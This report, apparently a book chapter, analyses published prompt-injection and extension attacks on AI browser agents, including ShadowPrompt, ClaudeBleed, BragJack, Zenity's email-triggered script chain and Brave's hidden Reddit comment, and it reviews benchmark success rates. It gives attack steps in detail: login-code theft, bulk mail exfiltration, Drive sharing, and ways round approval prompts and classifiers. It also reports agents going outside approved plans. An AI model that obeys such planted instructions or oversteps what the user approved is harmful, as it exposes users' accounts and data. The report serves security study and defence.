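The security company Koi discovered that the extension accepted this message from every subdomain of claude.ai. It named the resulting attack ShadowPrompt and published it in March 2026. One subdomain hosted an outside company's CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from bots. An old version of the CAPTCHA, which Arkose Labs supplied, was still online and had an XSS flaw.

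A hostile page could load the CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and use the flaw to run a script there. The script could then send Claude a prompt, which the extension accepted because it came from a subdomain of claude.ai. The user only had to visit the page. Koi demonstrated that an attacker could steal a token that gave lasting access to a Google account, including Gmail and Drive.

The same-origin policy treats a domain's subdomains as separate origins, but the extension trusted them all equally. As a result, a mistake in an outside company's CAPTCHA could give an attacker control of an agent with more than 3 million users. ShadowPrompt was more practical than the attacks by Lee and colleagues because the attacker needed neither control of a renderer process nor any software on the victim's computer.

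Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic changed the extension to accept these messages only from the exact origin `https://claude.ai`. Older copies of the extension remained exposed until Arkose Labs fixed the XSS flaw on 19 February. Koi retested five days later and found both problems fixed.

### LayerX and the code inside a trusted origin

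The January fix checked which origin a message came from, but code from several parties can run in the same origin. In April 2026 the security company LayerX showed that another extension could place a script in the main world of claude.ai, where it ran as part of the page. Any prompt the script sent to Claude therefore came from the permitted origin. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* reported the flaw under the name ClaudeBleed.

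LayerX used the flaw to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository and send email. In another demonstration, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Some approval prompts could be satisfied without human input.

This attack was harder to carry out than ShadowPrompt because the victim had to have installed the attacker's extension. LayerX stresses that the extension needed no special permissions, although it had to run a script on claude.ai. An extension with access to every site could already read the user's email, so the flaw would give it little additional access. The greater danger came from an extension with access only to claude.ai, because it could use Claude to reach sites that Chrome would otherwise have blocked it from accessing.

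Anthropic told LayerX it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. But version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part and added requests for the user's approval. LayerX found that its attack still worked when the user had chosen "Act without asking" mode. An attacker could also open a separate Claude panel that behaved as if that mode were on, even if the user had chosen a different mode.

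Anthropic later limited what an attacker could ask for by replacing free-text prompts from the website with nine fixed tasks, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026). Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person or a script had clicked the button that started a task, so another extension could still start one. The Hacker News confirmed this in version 1.0.80, which was current on 14 July.

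The fixed tasks are an improvement because an attacker can no longer write the request. Starting a task does not by itself send the user's email to the attacker, and in the default mode the user still has to approve it. But a task that reads email could expose Claude to instructions in a hostile message, and the attacker could choose when that happens. Anthropic closed Manifold's report because an earlier report already covered the underlying problem. Anthropic said the earlier report "remains open pending a complete fix".

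LayerX recommended that Anthropic authenticate messages with tokens, accept them only from trusted extensions and tie each approval to a specific action. Tokens would help only if hostile code in the page could not obtain them, and it is difficult to keep them from code that runs in the same JavaScript environment as the site's own. Accepting requests only from the extension's own panel, as Lee and colleagues advise, would have blocked the messages used in both ShadowPrompt and LayerX's attack, but it would also stop Anthropic's website from starting tasks in the extension.

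### BragJack and panels that are websites

That remedy is harder to apply when the panel is a website. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, a set of attacks that Forever Security published in September 2026. They affected the four browsers in the title and Claude in Chrome. In these products, a browser component carries out commands that arrive through one of the vendor's trusted web pages. A malicious extension could alter such a page and send commands from it.

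The weak point differed between products. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* reports that Comet accepted commands from several Perplexity addresses, including a test site less protected than the main one. Comet's flaw repeats the mistake behind ShadowPrompt. For Claude, the researchers used a marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel, according to the consultancy Ankura (2026).

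In Chrome, the extension could read files on the user's computer and turn on the camera and microphone, but could not direct the agent. In the other four products, it could make the agent act for the attacker. The attacks worked only if the victim had installed the extension, and The Hacker News reported none outside the researchers' demonstrations.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. Ankura says the vendors have patched the flaws, but the findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no official vulnerability records and rest on Forever Security's account. Google has also announced a ban on Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants, according to Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome*. The ban may keep some malicious extensions out of Google's store, but it does not fix an agent that accepts their commands.

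Gal Weizman, the researcher behind BragJack, reported a related flaw in November. His *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension with control of claude.ai could send commands to Claude's desktop agent through a feature called Dispatch, even when that agent was on another computer. Anthropic planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October 2026, but Weizman says other features for controlling Claude remotely have the same design. He argues that a logged-in web session is not evidence that the user authorised a command on their computer.

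## Attacks demonstrated against working products

Text on a web page can have the same effect on an agent as a forged message. In three published demonstrations, researchers left instructions in a forum comment, a social media thread and an email, and agents that read them acted in the user's accounts. Comet and ChatGPT Atlas opened, read and typed into pages much as a person would, while Claude in Chrome could also run code. Comparing the three attacks helps show how much of the harm depended on the ability to run code.

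### A forum comment that led to a mailbox

Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated the flaw they had found in Comet with a comment on Reddit, a discussion site. They put their instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. The attack then went as follows:

1. The user opened the Reddit post and pressed Comet's button for a summary.
2. The agent read the hidden comment with the rest of the page and followed it.
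3. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and noted the email address.
4. It started a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code.
5. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
6. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the original comment.

The attacker could then log in to the user's Perplexity account. The user had done nothing except ask for a summary.

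This attack did not require a browser bug or a tool for running scripts. The same-origin policy did not stop it, because the model itself carried the code from one site to another. A ban on contacting unfamiliar servers would not have stopped it either, because the data left through Reddit, which the user had chosen to visit.

The agent stole very little data, but a login code can give access to a whole account. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser should need to open someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

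The researchers' employer, Brave, makes a competing browser and was developing similar features, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. It published a full record of its dealings with Perplexity. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and introduced a first fix two days later. Brave found that fix incomplete on 28 July. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It later added that Perplexity had still not fully prevented this kind of attack, and reported the problem again.

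Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to fix it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. This is compatible with Brave's account if Perplexity meant the particular attack and Brave meant the wider weakness. PPC Land reports that two months later Brave found that instructions in screenshots could also steer Comet.

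Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests done before Perplexity launched the browser. In one, injected text made the agent collect email from Gmail and send it to an attacker's address. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch. Brave's attack on the released product also reached Gmail, but by a different route.

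### Messages to every contact and an order on Amazon

Zenity presented its attack on Atlas on 5 August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Zenity sells products for securing AI agents, so it benefits from alarming findings. But its account is detailed, and OpenAI did not dispute that the attack worked.

Atlas had fewer capabilities than Claude in Chrome. According to Futurism, OpenAI stated on its help page that the agent "cannot run code in the browser". Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not get it to run new JavaScript either. Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the agentic browsers it had tested.

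Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks that began with a comment under a post on X. In one, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment sent the agent to a website the researchers had built, where instructions directed it to WhatsApp Web. The user was already logged in there, and Atlas read the contact list and sent every contact a phishing message from the user's account. The attack did not break WhatsApp's encryption, because the agent was using the service as the user would.

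The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* calls this a worm-like attack because the message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too. The demonstration showed only the first round. For the attack to spread further, recipients would have to pass the request to vulnerable agents of their own.

Atlas had four safeguards that might have stopped the messages. Two classifiers examined the page, another check looked for unwanted actions on sensitive sites, and the model's instructions required it to ask the user before sending anything. All four depended on a model's judgement of what was happening, and Zenity got past each of them. Atlas marked WhatsApp as sensitive and kept a red warning on the screen while it sent the messages.

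The other attack led Atlas to Amazon, where it put a tablet in the user's basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It stopped at the final purchase button, and the researchers could not get it to click after a couple of days of trying. Zenity Labs attributes this to a limit in Atlas's code that applied regardless of what the model inferred the user wanted.

The order went through anyway, because Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place it. Rufus had received no injected instructions and treated the request as the customer's. It then described the tablet as an Xbox.

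The block on the button worked, but it covered only one way of buying something. A limit on spending would have had to apply to every way to check out, including those that another company controlled. Perplexity had a similar problem with local files. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of its attacks on five products, Zenity used a calendar invitation to steal files, Perplexity then blocked Comet's access to them, and Zenity got around the block twice.

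Zenity reported both Atlas attacks on 11 January 2026. On 17 February OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was actively working on resistance to them. Unlike Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report, Zenity's included the end-to-end injection that OpenAI wanted.

In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the vulnerabilities as unpatched, and Zenity said they could not be patched because the agent's job is to read content and act on it. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had deployed an update "to address the issue" earlier in the year, and that the protections also covered the browser functions in the new ChatGPT app. Zenity did not report testing that update, and OpenAI closed Atlas four days after the presentation.

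In December 2025, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers would probably never go away, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. An update could therefore have stopped these two attacks without removing the weakness behind them.

### One email read by Claude in Chrome

The attack on Claude in Chrome began with an email that looked like an invitation to coffee but also contained instructions for the agent. According to Zenity Labs, when the user asked Claude to summarise recent messages, Claude read the email and ran JavaScript in the Gmail page. At first the script only displayed a small message box, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker can run code in a page.

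The attack worked in both approval modes the extension offered at the time. In "Act without asking", Claude proceeded by itself, while in "Ask before acting", it first proposed a plan with a list of websites for the user to approve. The second mode did not prevent the attack because the script tool did not depend on that approval.

In an earlier analysis of the extension, Zenity Labs asked Claude to summarise a page and approved a simple plan for doing so. Claude then also visited Wikipedia, which the plan did not mention. The test involved no attacker, but it showed that the approved list of sites did not reliably confine the agent.

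The researchers then replaced the harmless script with their own code and extended the attack in stages. The table shows what they achieved and how the script tool helped.

| Stage | Result | What running code added |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | The text of the user's messages went to the researchers' server | The script retrieved messages in bulk without opening them on the screen |
| Files | Every file in the user's Google Drive became available to an outside account, with permission to edit | The script sent the sharing requests as the user, in batches |
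| Other accounts | The researchers gained access to the user's accounts on Slack, X and Claude | The script watched the mailbox for login codes and passed them on as they arrived |

In the mail stage, the script obtained a list of recent messages from Gmail, fetched each one and exfiltrated their contents. Gmail accepted the requests because they came from the user's authenticated session. Claude then wrote the summary the user had asked for, so the task appeared to have gone normally. Zenity describes the target as the entire inbox, but a list of recent messages might not include older mail.

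The file-sharing stage did more lasting damage. Once the attacker's account had permission to edit the files, the attacker no longer needed the user's session. Changing the password or logging out everywhere would not remove that permission. The user would have to notice that the files had been shared and revoke the access.

Zenity calls its attacks "zero-click", meaning that they work without the victim clicking on anything. The term doesn't fully fit the attack involving files, because in "Ask before acting" mode the user first approved a plan that included Google Drive as well as email. The plan looked reasonable, but the user could have refused it.

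To take over the other accounts, the researchers started a login or a password reset in the user's name. The service emailed a code or link, the script in the user's browser found it, and the researchers used it to log in. For Slack, a second copy of Claude under the researchers' control filled in the login page and solved its CAPTCHA. For Claude's own website, the new session gave access to the user's earlier conversations, uploaded files and any connected services, such as a calendar.

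The researchers used the mailbox to create new Slack and X sessions on their own computers, so they did not need to copy the session cookies for those sites. Separating the sites from Gmail in the browser could not prevent this, because the sites accept access to a person's email as evidence of identity.

### How much the script tool mattered

The attack on Comet also took a login code from Gmail and used it to enter another account. Removing Claude's script tool would therefore not have eliminated the risk of account takeover. The tool mainly changed the scale of the attack and how easy it was to notice.

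After a single decision by the model, the script could copy mail in bulk, and it shared the Google Drive files in bulk too. Sharing each file in a large Drive by clicking would have taken far longer and given the user plenty of time to notice.

Speed also matters for login codes, which often expire within minutes. A clicking agent can fetch one code, as Comet did, but it has to be told when to look. Zenity's script kept checking the mailbox while the researchers worked on the login from another computer, so the script and the researchers could coordinate without further action by the model.

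Zenity's script also bypassed Google Drive's sharing menu, and any warning there, by sending the sharing requests itself with credentials available in the page.

The most important difference was that Claude never received a description of most of these actions. On Atlas, the attack required the model itself to open WhatsApp and send each message. In Zenity's attack on Claude, the model approved one script that appeared harmless. The instructions to copy the mail and share the files were in code that it had not read.

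Script tools generally resemble cross-site scripting, but the more specific danger is that the attacker's code, once running, no longer depends on misleading the model. The script can continue while the model returns to the user's task and performs it correctly.

### Why the visible text of a script is weak evidence

Claude judged the code before running it. According to Zenity Labs, it refused scripts that openly read sensitive parts of the page or contacted a server, as well as code that looked deliberately obscured. Those refusals are evidence that checking code can stop simple attacks. The attack succeeded because the script Claude accepted loaded other code from a server the researchers controlled.

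Programmers routinely use libraries, which are collections of code that other people have written, instead of writing every function themselves. A short script can load a library by name and call one of its functions. Someone reading the script can see where the library is supposed to come from and what the function is called, but not what the function does.

A function's name, like the name of a site-defined tool, is not a reliable guide to what it does. A function can also do the expected job and something else at the same time, so a correct result does not show that the code was safe. The code loaded in Zenity's attack returned the expected kind of value and gave neither Claude nor the user a reason to suspect it.

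A more careful reviewer could fetch the library and read it before allowing the script to run. That would help, but the server might send different code to the browser, and the library might load further code. To be sure of what it had approved, the reviewer would need to lock the exact contents of everything the script could load.

Loading a library is too common on the web to be good evidence of an attack, but an agent that is only counting table rows or summarising an inbox has much less need to do it. A rule against loading outside code would therefore block some legitimate work, but probably not much of what an ordinary user does. The rule would be more dependable if the browser or the executor enforced it than if it relied on the model to recognise a dangerous script.

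Even then, what the visible code did would depend on the page it ran in. Reading the code is a useful check, but an agent should not be allowed to run a script in someone's mailbox on the basis of that check alone.

### From a working attack to an estimate of risk

Each of these demonstrations proves that an attack was possible in the product and version the researchers used, since one success is enough to prove that. The results matter even though the researchers chose favourable conditions, because a real attacker could look for the same conditions.

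Brave and Zenity published successful runs but not the number of attempts, so their demonstrations do not show how often the attacks would succeed. Zenity repeatedly adapted its Atlas attack until it worked, and an attacker would have to repeat some of that effort whenever a model or safeguard changed. Estimating a success rate requires running a fixed set of attacks a known number of times and recording the failures.

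The risk also depends on what the victim asks the agent to do. People often ask an assistant to summarise their email, so the scenario for Claude in Chrome is realistic. Asking an agent to sign up for a newsletter from a particular thread on X is less common. In every case, the user also had to be logged in to the accounts the attacker wanted. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people with little effort, so an attack that usually fails could still be worthwhile.

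None of the three accounts reports a victim outside the researchers' own tests, but later summaries can obscure this. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes the flaws as "causing significant harm" to users. It presents the messages to WhatsApp contacts as harm that had occurred, while also calling the attack a proof of concept. The entry concerns a conference demonstration, so counting it as a crime would be a mistake. The monitor labels the summary as AI-generated.

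Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that Zenity found more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. This is good evidence that the weakness is not limited to one company. But the products may not be equally risky, because the issues differed in what they exposed and how much an attacker had to do.

### Anthropic's response and later changes

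Zenity reported the script execution in Claude in Chrome on 27 December 2025, nine days after Anthropic opened the extension's beta to all paying subscribers. Zenity reported the full chain, including the account takeovers, on 12 January 2026. HackerOne, the platform that handled them, closed the second report the next day as a duplicate of the first.

The first report was closed on 27 January as "informative", a category for reports that do not lead to an immediate fix. On the same day, Anthropic told Zenity that the second report was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. Zenity Labs said in August that the weaknesses still existed.

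Anthropic may have reached this decision because of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025. The policy excluded adversarial testing of models, problems with the content of prompts and responses, and account takeovers. Anthropic asked people to report model safety problems to a separate address. The exclusion for account takeovers seems aimed mainly at people who attack other people's accounts, but the other two exclusions could easily cover prompt injection.

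The policy allowed a different outcome, because it covered cross-site scripting and left the exclusions to Anthropic's discretion. Zenity's findings also concerned more than the model's answers, since the extension let a script run without the site approval that the user might have expected. A different model might have refused to run the script, but a change to the extension could have restricted the tool regardless of what the model decided.

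On 7 May 2026, Anthropic moved its disclosure programme to a public bug bounty, which pays for some reports. The new rules still exclude account takeovers and problems with model content and responses. But Anthropic treats ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, as vulnerabilities, and it mentions in the rules a project to fix them more thoroughly. This is a sensible precedent for browser agents, because when an approval step fails to control a powerful tool, the software is partly at fault, even if injected text led the model to use the tool.

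Anthropic had acknowledged the general danger of prompt injection before Zenity's reports. When it announced a pilot of the extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, it said it still had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release. That November, it reported significant progress and new safeguards. On 26 August 2026, three weeks after Zenity's presentation, it made the extension generally available on paid plans, saying its defences gave it the confidence to do so.

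Anthropic's current advice is more cautious than the release announcement. It tells users that the risk "is not zero" and that a successful attack could expose their data. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company information. It also holds users responsible for the messages Claude sends and the data it accesses on their behalf. That rule would be hard to apply fairly in Zenity's scenario, where the user asked for an email summary and did not see what the script did.

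The permissions guide prohibits Claude from "Completing instructions from emails or web content" in every approval mode. The demonstrated attack got an earlier version of the product to do this. The prohibition describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, but it is not a technical barrier like the one that stopped Atlas at the purchase button.

The August release changed the protections around the agent. Probes look for injected instructions in the content Claude reads and warn the model when they find a likely attack. A classifier, now on by default, compares each action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't match. Anthropic's own tests showed much better resistance to prompt injection than in late 2025.

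A classifier that compares an action with the user's request might reject Zenity's script without knowing what the server would send, because summarizing recent email does not normally require code from an unfamiliar server. It could still allow the script if an attacker made it look necessary for the task. Zenity published its attack before the new checks were introduced, and Anthropic does not mention the attack or the JavaScript tool in its announcement, so neither account shows whether the attack would still work.

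Users can also turn off the classifier's checks by choosing "Skip all approvals", which Anthropic recommends only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task. An inbox rarely meets that condition, because anyone who knows the address can send text to it.

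## Experiments on how often injected instructions succeed

Controlled experiments count failures as well as successes, unlike the demonstrations by Brave and Zenity. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from what researchers chose to test and how they counted, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

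### SOPBench and data carried between sites

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench to measure how often an agent moves private data between two sites that the same-origin policy would keep apart. Each run has two stages:

1. The user asks the agent to do an ordinary job on a page that holds private information, such as an airline booking. The researchers call this page the source.
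2. The user then asks for an ordinary job on a page from another origin, the sink, such as replying to a comment. An attacker has left instructions there telling the agent to write the private information into that page.

SOPBench tests whether an agent will give away information that is still in its interaction history. It does not test whether an attacker could send the agent into a mailbox to fetch information, as Brave and Zenity did.

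The ten kinds of source page are online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, personnel portals, document workspaces, insurers and pharmacies. The five kinds of sink are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which gives 50 pairs. The researchers had GPT-5.4 generate most of the pages, so the tests exposed no real person's data and posted nothing to live sites.

A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data that the injected instruction asked for. A run in which the agent leaked all but one of a customer's details would not count. The published rates therefore probably understate how often agents leaked data.

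The researchers tested two types of attack. In the manual attack, they wrote instructions that looked like normal page content. In the optimised attack, one model wrote candidate instructions, the agent ran the whole two-stage task with each candidate, and a second model scored the result and diagnosed why the candidate had worked or failed. The best candidates became the starting point for the next round. This attacker must be able to query the same agent many times, but doesn't need to know how it works internally.

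The researchers tested three open-source agents (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) with several models, and ran each agent-model pair 100 times. The table gives representative results.

| Agent and model | Data and destination | Manual attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Shopping data to Reddit | 42% | 54% |
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Pharmacy data to Reddit | 5% | 31% |
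| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Pharmacy data to Google Forms | 100% | 100% |
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | Email data to X | 27% | 62% |
| SeeAct, GPT-5.4 | Email data to X | 100% | 100% |
| SeeAct, OpenAI o3 | Airline data to Reddit | 42% | 84% |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5.4 | Banking data to Google Forms | 43% | 91% |

An agent's resistance to injection could vary widely between sites, even with the same model. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked pharmacy data in 5% of manual attacks on Reddit pages and in all of those on Google Forms. On Google Forms, its rate was 100% for nine of the ten kinds of data. This is probably because forms exist to collect information, so a request for the user's details looks normal there. An attacker can also own the whole form, but controls only a post or a comment on Reddit. The pattern does not hold for every agent. VisualWebArena with GPT-5.4 leaked banking data less often to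 Google Forms than to Discord.

The success rate also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 leaked email data to X in every manual attack when it ran in SeeAct, but in only 27% of them when it ran in BrowserOS, whose built-in instructions warn the model about prompt injection. The warning may explain part of the difference, but the two agents differ in many other ways.

Optimised attacks usually succeeded more often than manual ones, and the improvement was largest where manual attacks had done badly. In one exception, against VisualWebArena with o3, manual attacks moved shopping data to GitHub every time, while optimised attacks did so 84% of the time.

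Generated pages could have made the attacks unrealistically easy, so the researchers repeated a small part of the experiment with BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages. With GPT-5.4 and manual attacks, success rates ranged from 40% to 98%, which suggests that the generated pages were not the reason the attacks worked.

### Three runs each for Comet and Atlas

The researchers also tested Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, but had to operate these commercial products by hand. They ran each pair three times and used only the manual attack. Two successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%, so the result for any one pair is very weak evidence of its true success rate.

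Across all 50 pairs, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 when it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comet had refused simple page instructions in the University of Washington tests a few months earlier, so its refusal of one crude attack was evidently a poor guide to its general resistance.

### Violations without an attacker

In one SOPBench test, BrowserOS violated the same-origin policy in 100% of runs, although nobody attacked it. This rate was a result of the test's setup. The researchers embedded the source page in a frame inside the sink page, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it. The agent also read the frame, so its summary put private data from one origin into a page from another.

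The agent arguably did what the user asked. When it visited the two pages one after the other, with no injected instructions, Wang and colleagues saw no violations. Modern sites and browsers also generally keep logged-in pages out of other sites' frames. The 100% result is good evidence that agents ignore the boundary around a frame, but it doesn't mean they routinely leak data between tabs.

### Attacks that look like help with the task

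In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that appeared to support the user's request. They built a travel website with a comment section, posted hostile comments, and asked agents to summarise or analyse the page. A comment might claim that the agent would find better information elsewhere.

Researchers tried nine kinds of attack on four agents with different levels of access. Do Browser was an extension in the user's own browser. It joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone on, because the user had earlier allowed the meeting site to use them, and it also revealed a saved Facebook password and sent it to the researchers' server. Browser Use started a fresh browser on the user's computer, with no logins but with access to local files, and it leaked one of those files. OpenOperator ran on a remote machine, where an attacker could do little except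 waste the agent's time, and it reloaded a page until it crashed.

OpenAI's Operator, which also ran remotely, was harder to steer. It usually asked before posting anything, but it posted an embarrassing comment when the user had said they would be away and wanted the task handled from start to finish. Giving an agent more independence may therefore make an attack more likely to succeed, even if the user changes no security settings.

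Shapira and colleagues measured their headline success rate of 80% to 100% only on Browser Use. They tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks meant to redirect the agent or stop its work succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, and those meant to steal files or post on social media succeeded in 80% to 100%.

For the more complex attacks, the researchers sometimes reworded the instructions for a particular model. The success rates therefore reflect what a patient attacker could achieve, not how often a first attempt would work. An observed rate of 80% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

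### Attacks that let the user's task finish

In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that makes the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in the user's task. The agent carries out that goal and then returns to its work. The attack is designed this way because an agent that abandons its task gives the user a reason to investigate.

In one experiment, which adapted two existing benchmarks, the agent had to move through a series of pages or folders to answer a question. The attacker could put text in at most three places along the way. The first text only guided the agent in a certain direction, the second presented the attacker's goal as a prerequisite, and the third sent the agent into a restricted area to carry out that goal. The main target was the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus.

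The table shows results from pages modelled on GitLab, a site for sharing code, with one attempt at each task.

| Length of task | Attack changed the agent's course at some point | Agent completed the attacker's goal | User's task succeeded without an attack | User's task succeeded under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 96% | 67% | 96% | 75% |
| Medium | 88% | 58% | 92% | 42% |
| Short | 75% | 50% | 100% | 92% |

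The attack succeeded most often on long tasks, where the agent reads more untrusted text. As a task went on, the agent also became more likely to continue along its existing path and worse at recognising whether that path was correct. This matters for products whose main appeal is working unattended for a long time.

In the long web tasks, the agent achieved both the user's goal and the attacker's in 48% of runs, compared with 17% under the best older attack. A user who checks only whether their own task was done would miss the attack in those runs.

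The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined, as the first two columns of results show. When the researchers added a defensive instruction to the model's system message, the share of long GitLab tasks in which the agent completed the attacker's goal fell from 67% to 29%, but the attack still changed the agent's course in 92% of those tasks. Reporting either figure alone would misrepresent how well the defence worked.

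Liu and colleagues simplified the harmful operations so that an agent would not appear safe just because it was unable to complete them. This isolates whether the model follows the attacker, but it also makes the completion rate higher than it would be for harder operations. The percentages imply only about 24 cases for each length of GitLab task, so the differences between lengths are uncertain.

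### No separate rate for agents that run JavaScript

None of these experiments measures how a script tool affects the success rate of injected instructions. SOPBench counts text the agent writes into a page. Shapira and colleagues list JavaScript as an ability of web agents but report no separate result for it. WebTrap concerns navigation. Anthropic's browser tests, which come closest to a product with a script tool, present attacks through screenshots and page reading and do not report script execution separately.

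The evidence that letting agents run JavaScript in web pages makes prompt injection worse comes from design analysis and from demonstrations such as Zenity's. Nobody can yet say how much it raises the success rate of attacks, which is a serious gap. A suitable experiment would test the same model on the same tasks and attacks, with and without the script tool.

It would also have to measure how much harm each successful attack does, as well as how often attacks succeed. An agent that forwards one email and an agent that runs a script copying hundreds each count as one success. If script tools mainly increase the harm from each successful attack, as Zenity's demonstration suggests, the success rate would hardly reflect it.

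### What the vendors report

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of attack success rates for browser use. It reported in August 2025, when it announced the pilot of Claude for Chrome, that safeguards had reduced the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The table adds its later figures, and those for the four newer models are from runs with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

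| Model or release | Attacker in the test | Without added safeguards | With the strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Anthropic's first set of test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | A program that combined known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Professional testers' attacks in 129 environments, with 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
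| Mythos 5 | The same | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | The same | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | The same | 3.70% | 0% |

Only the last four rows come from the same test, so the drop from 11.2% to zero in the right-hand column doesn't necessarily show steady progress. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did far worse than the older Opus 4.5. That could be because the model was weaker in this respect or because the newer attacks were stronger, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

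In that test, Anthropic ran its models in Claude Cowork. It chose environments where the agent was certain to see the attack, kept those environments out of the models' training, and used a program to check whether each attack succeeded. The strongest safeguards, called auto mode, combine the injection probes and the action classifier that Claude in Chrome also uses.

Auto mode reduced the success rate of injected instructions against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. This appears to be the source of the "less than 0.08%" that Anthropic gives users of Claude in Chrome. With only one success, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.002% and 0.4%.

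Zero successes in 1,290 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% if the attempts were independent. But each of the 129 environments was attacked ten times. If each environment counts as one piece of evidence, up to about 2% of similar environments could still contain a successful attack.

The Decoder reported that Opus 5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software, which is a reasonable description of the test result with auto mode on. Without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 environments. Claude Cowork always has the probes on as a safeguard, but Anthropic did not publish a success rate for browser attacks with the probes alone. Its test also does not cover other companies' products that use Claude models without auto mode.

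Newer releases seem to have kept or extended these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant than Opus 5. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces, which many browser agents also do.

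### Comparisons with OpenAI and Google

The available comparisons with OpenAI's and Google's models don't measure browser agents specifically. The security company Gray Swan built one benchmark with government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a computer. The organisers took the attacks from a public competition, choosing those that worked on many models.

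Anthropic ran this benchmark and reported the chance that an attacker would succeed within a given number of attempts. The chance for Opus 5 was 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it was 3.1% and 20.0%. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, reached 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. Muse Spark, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, reached 16.5% within the same number of attempts.

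Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have favored the competitors. The competition that produced the attacks had included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a target, and attacks developed against a model tend to work on it, so Anthropic considers that model's result not directly comparable.

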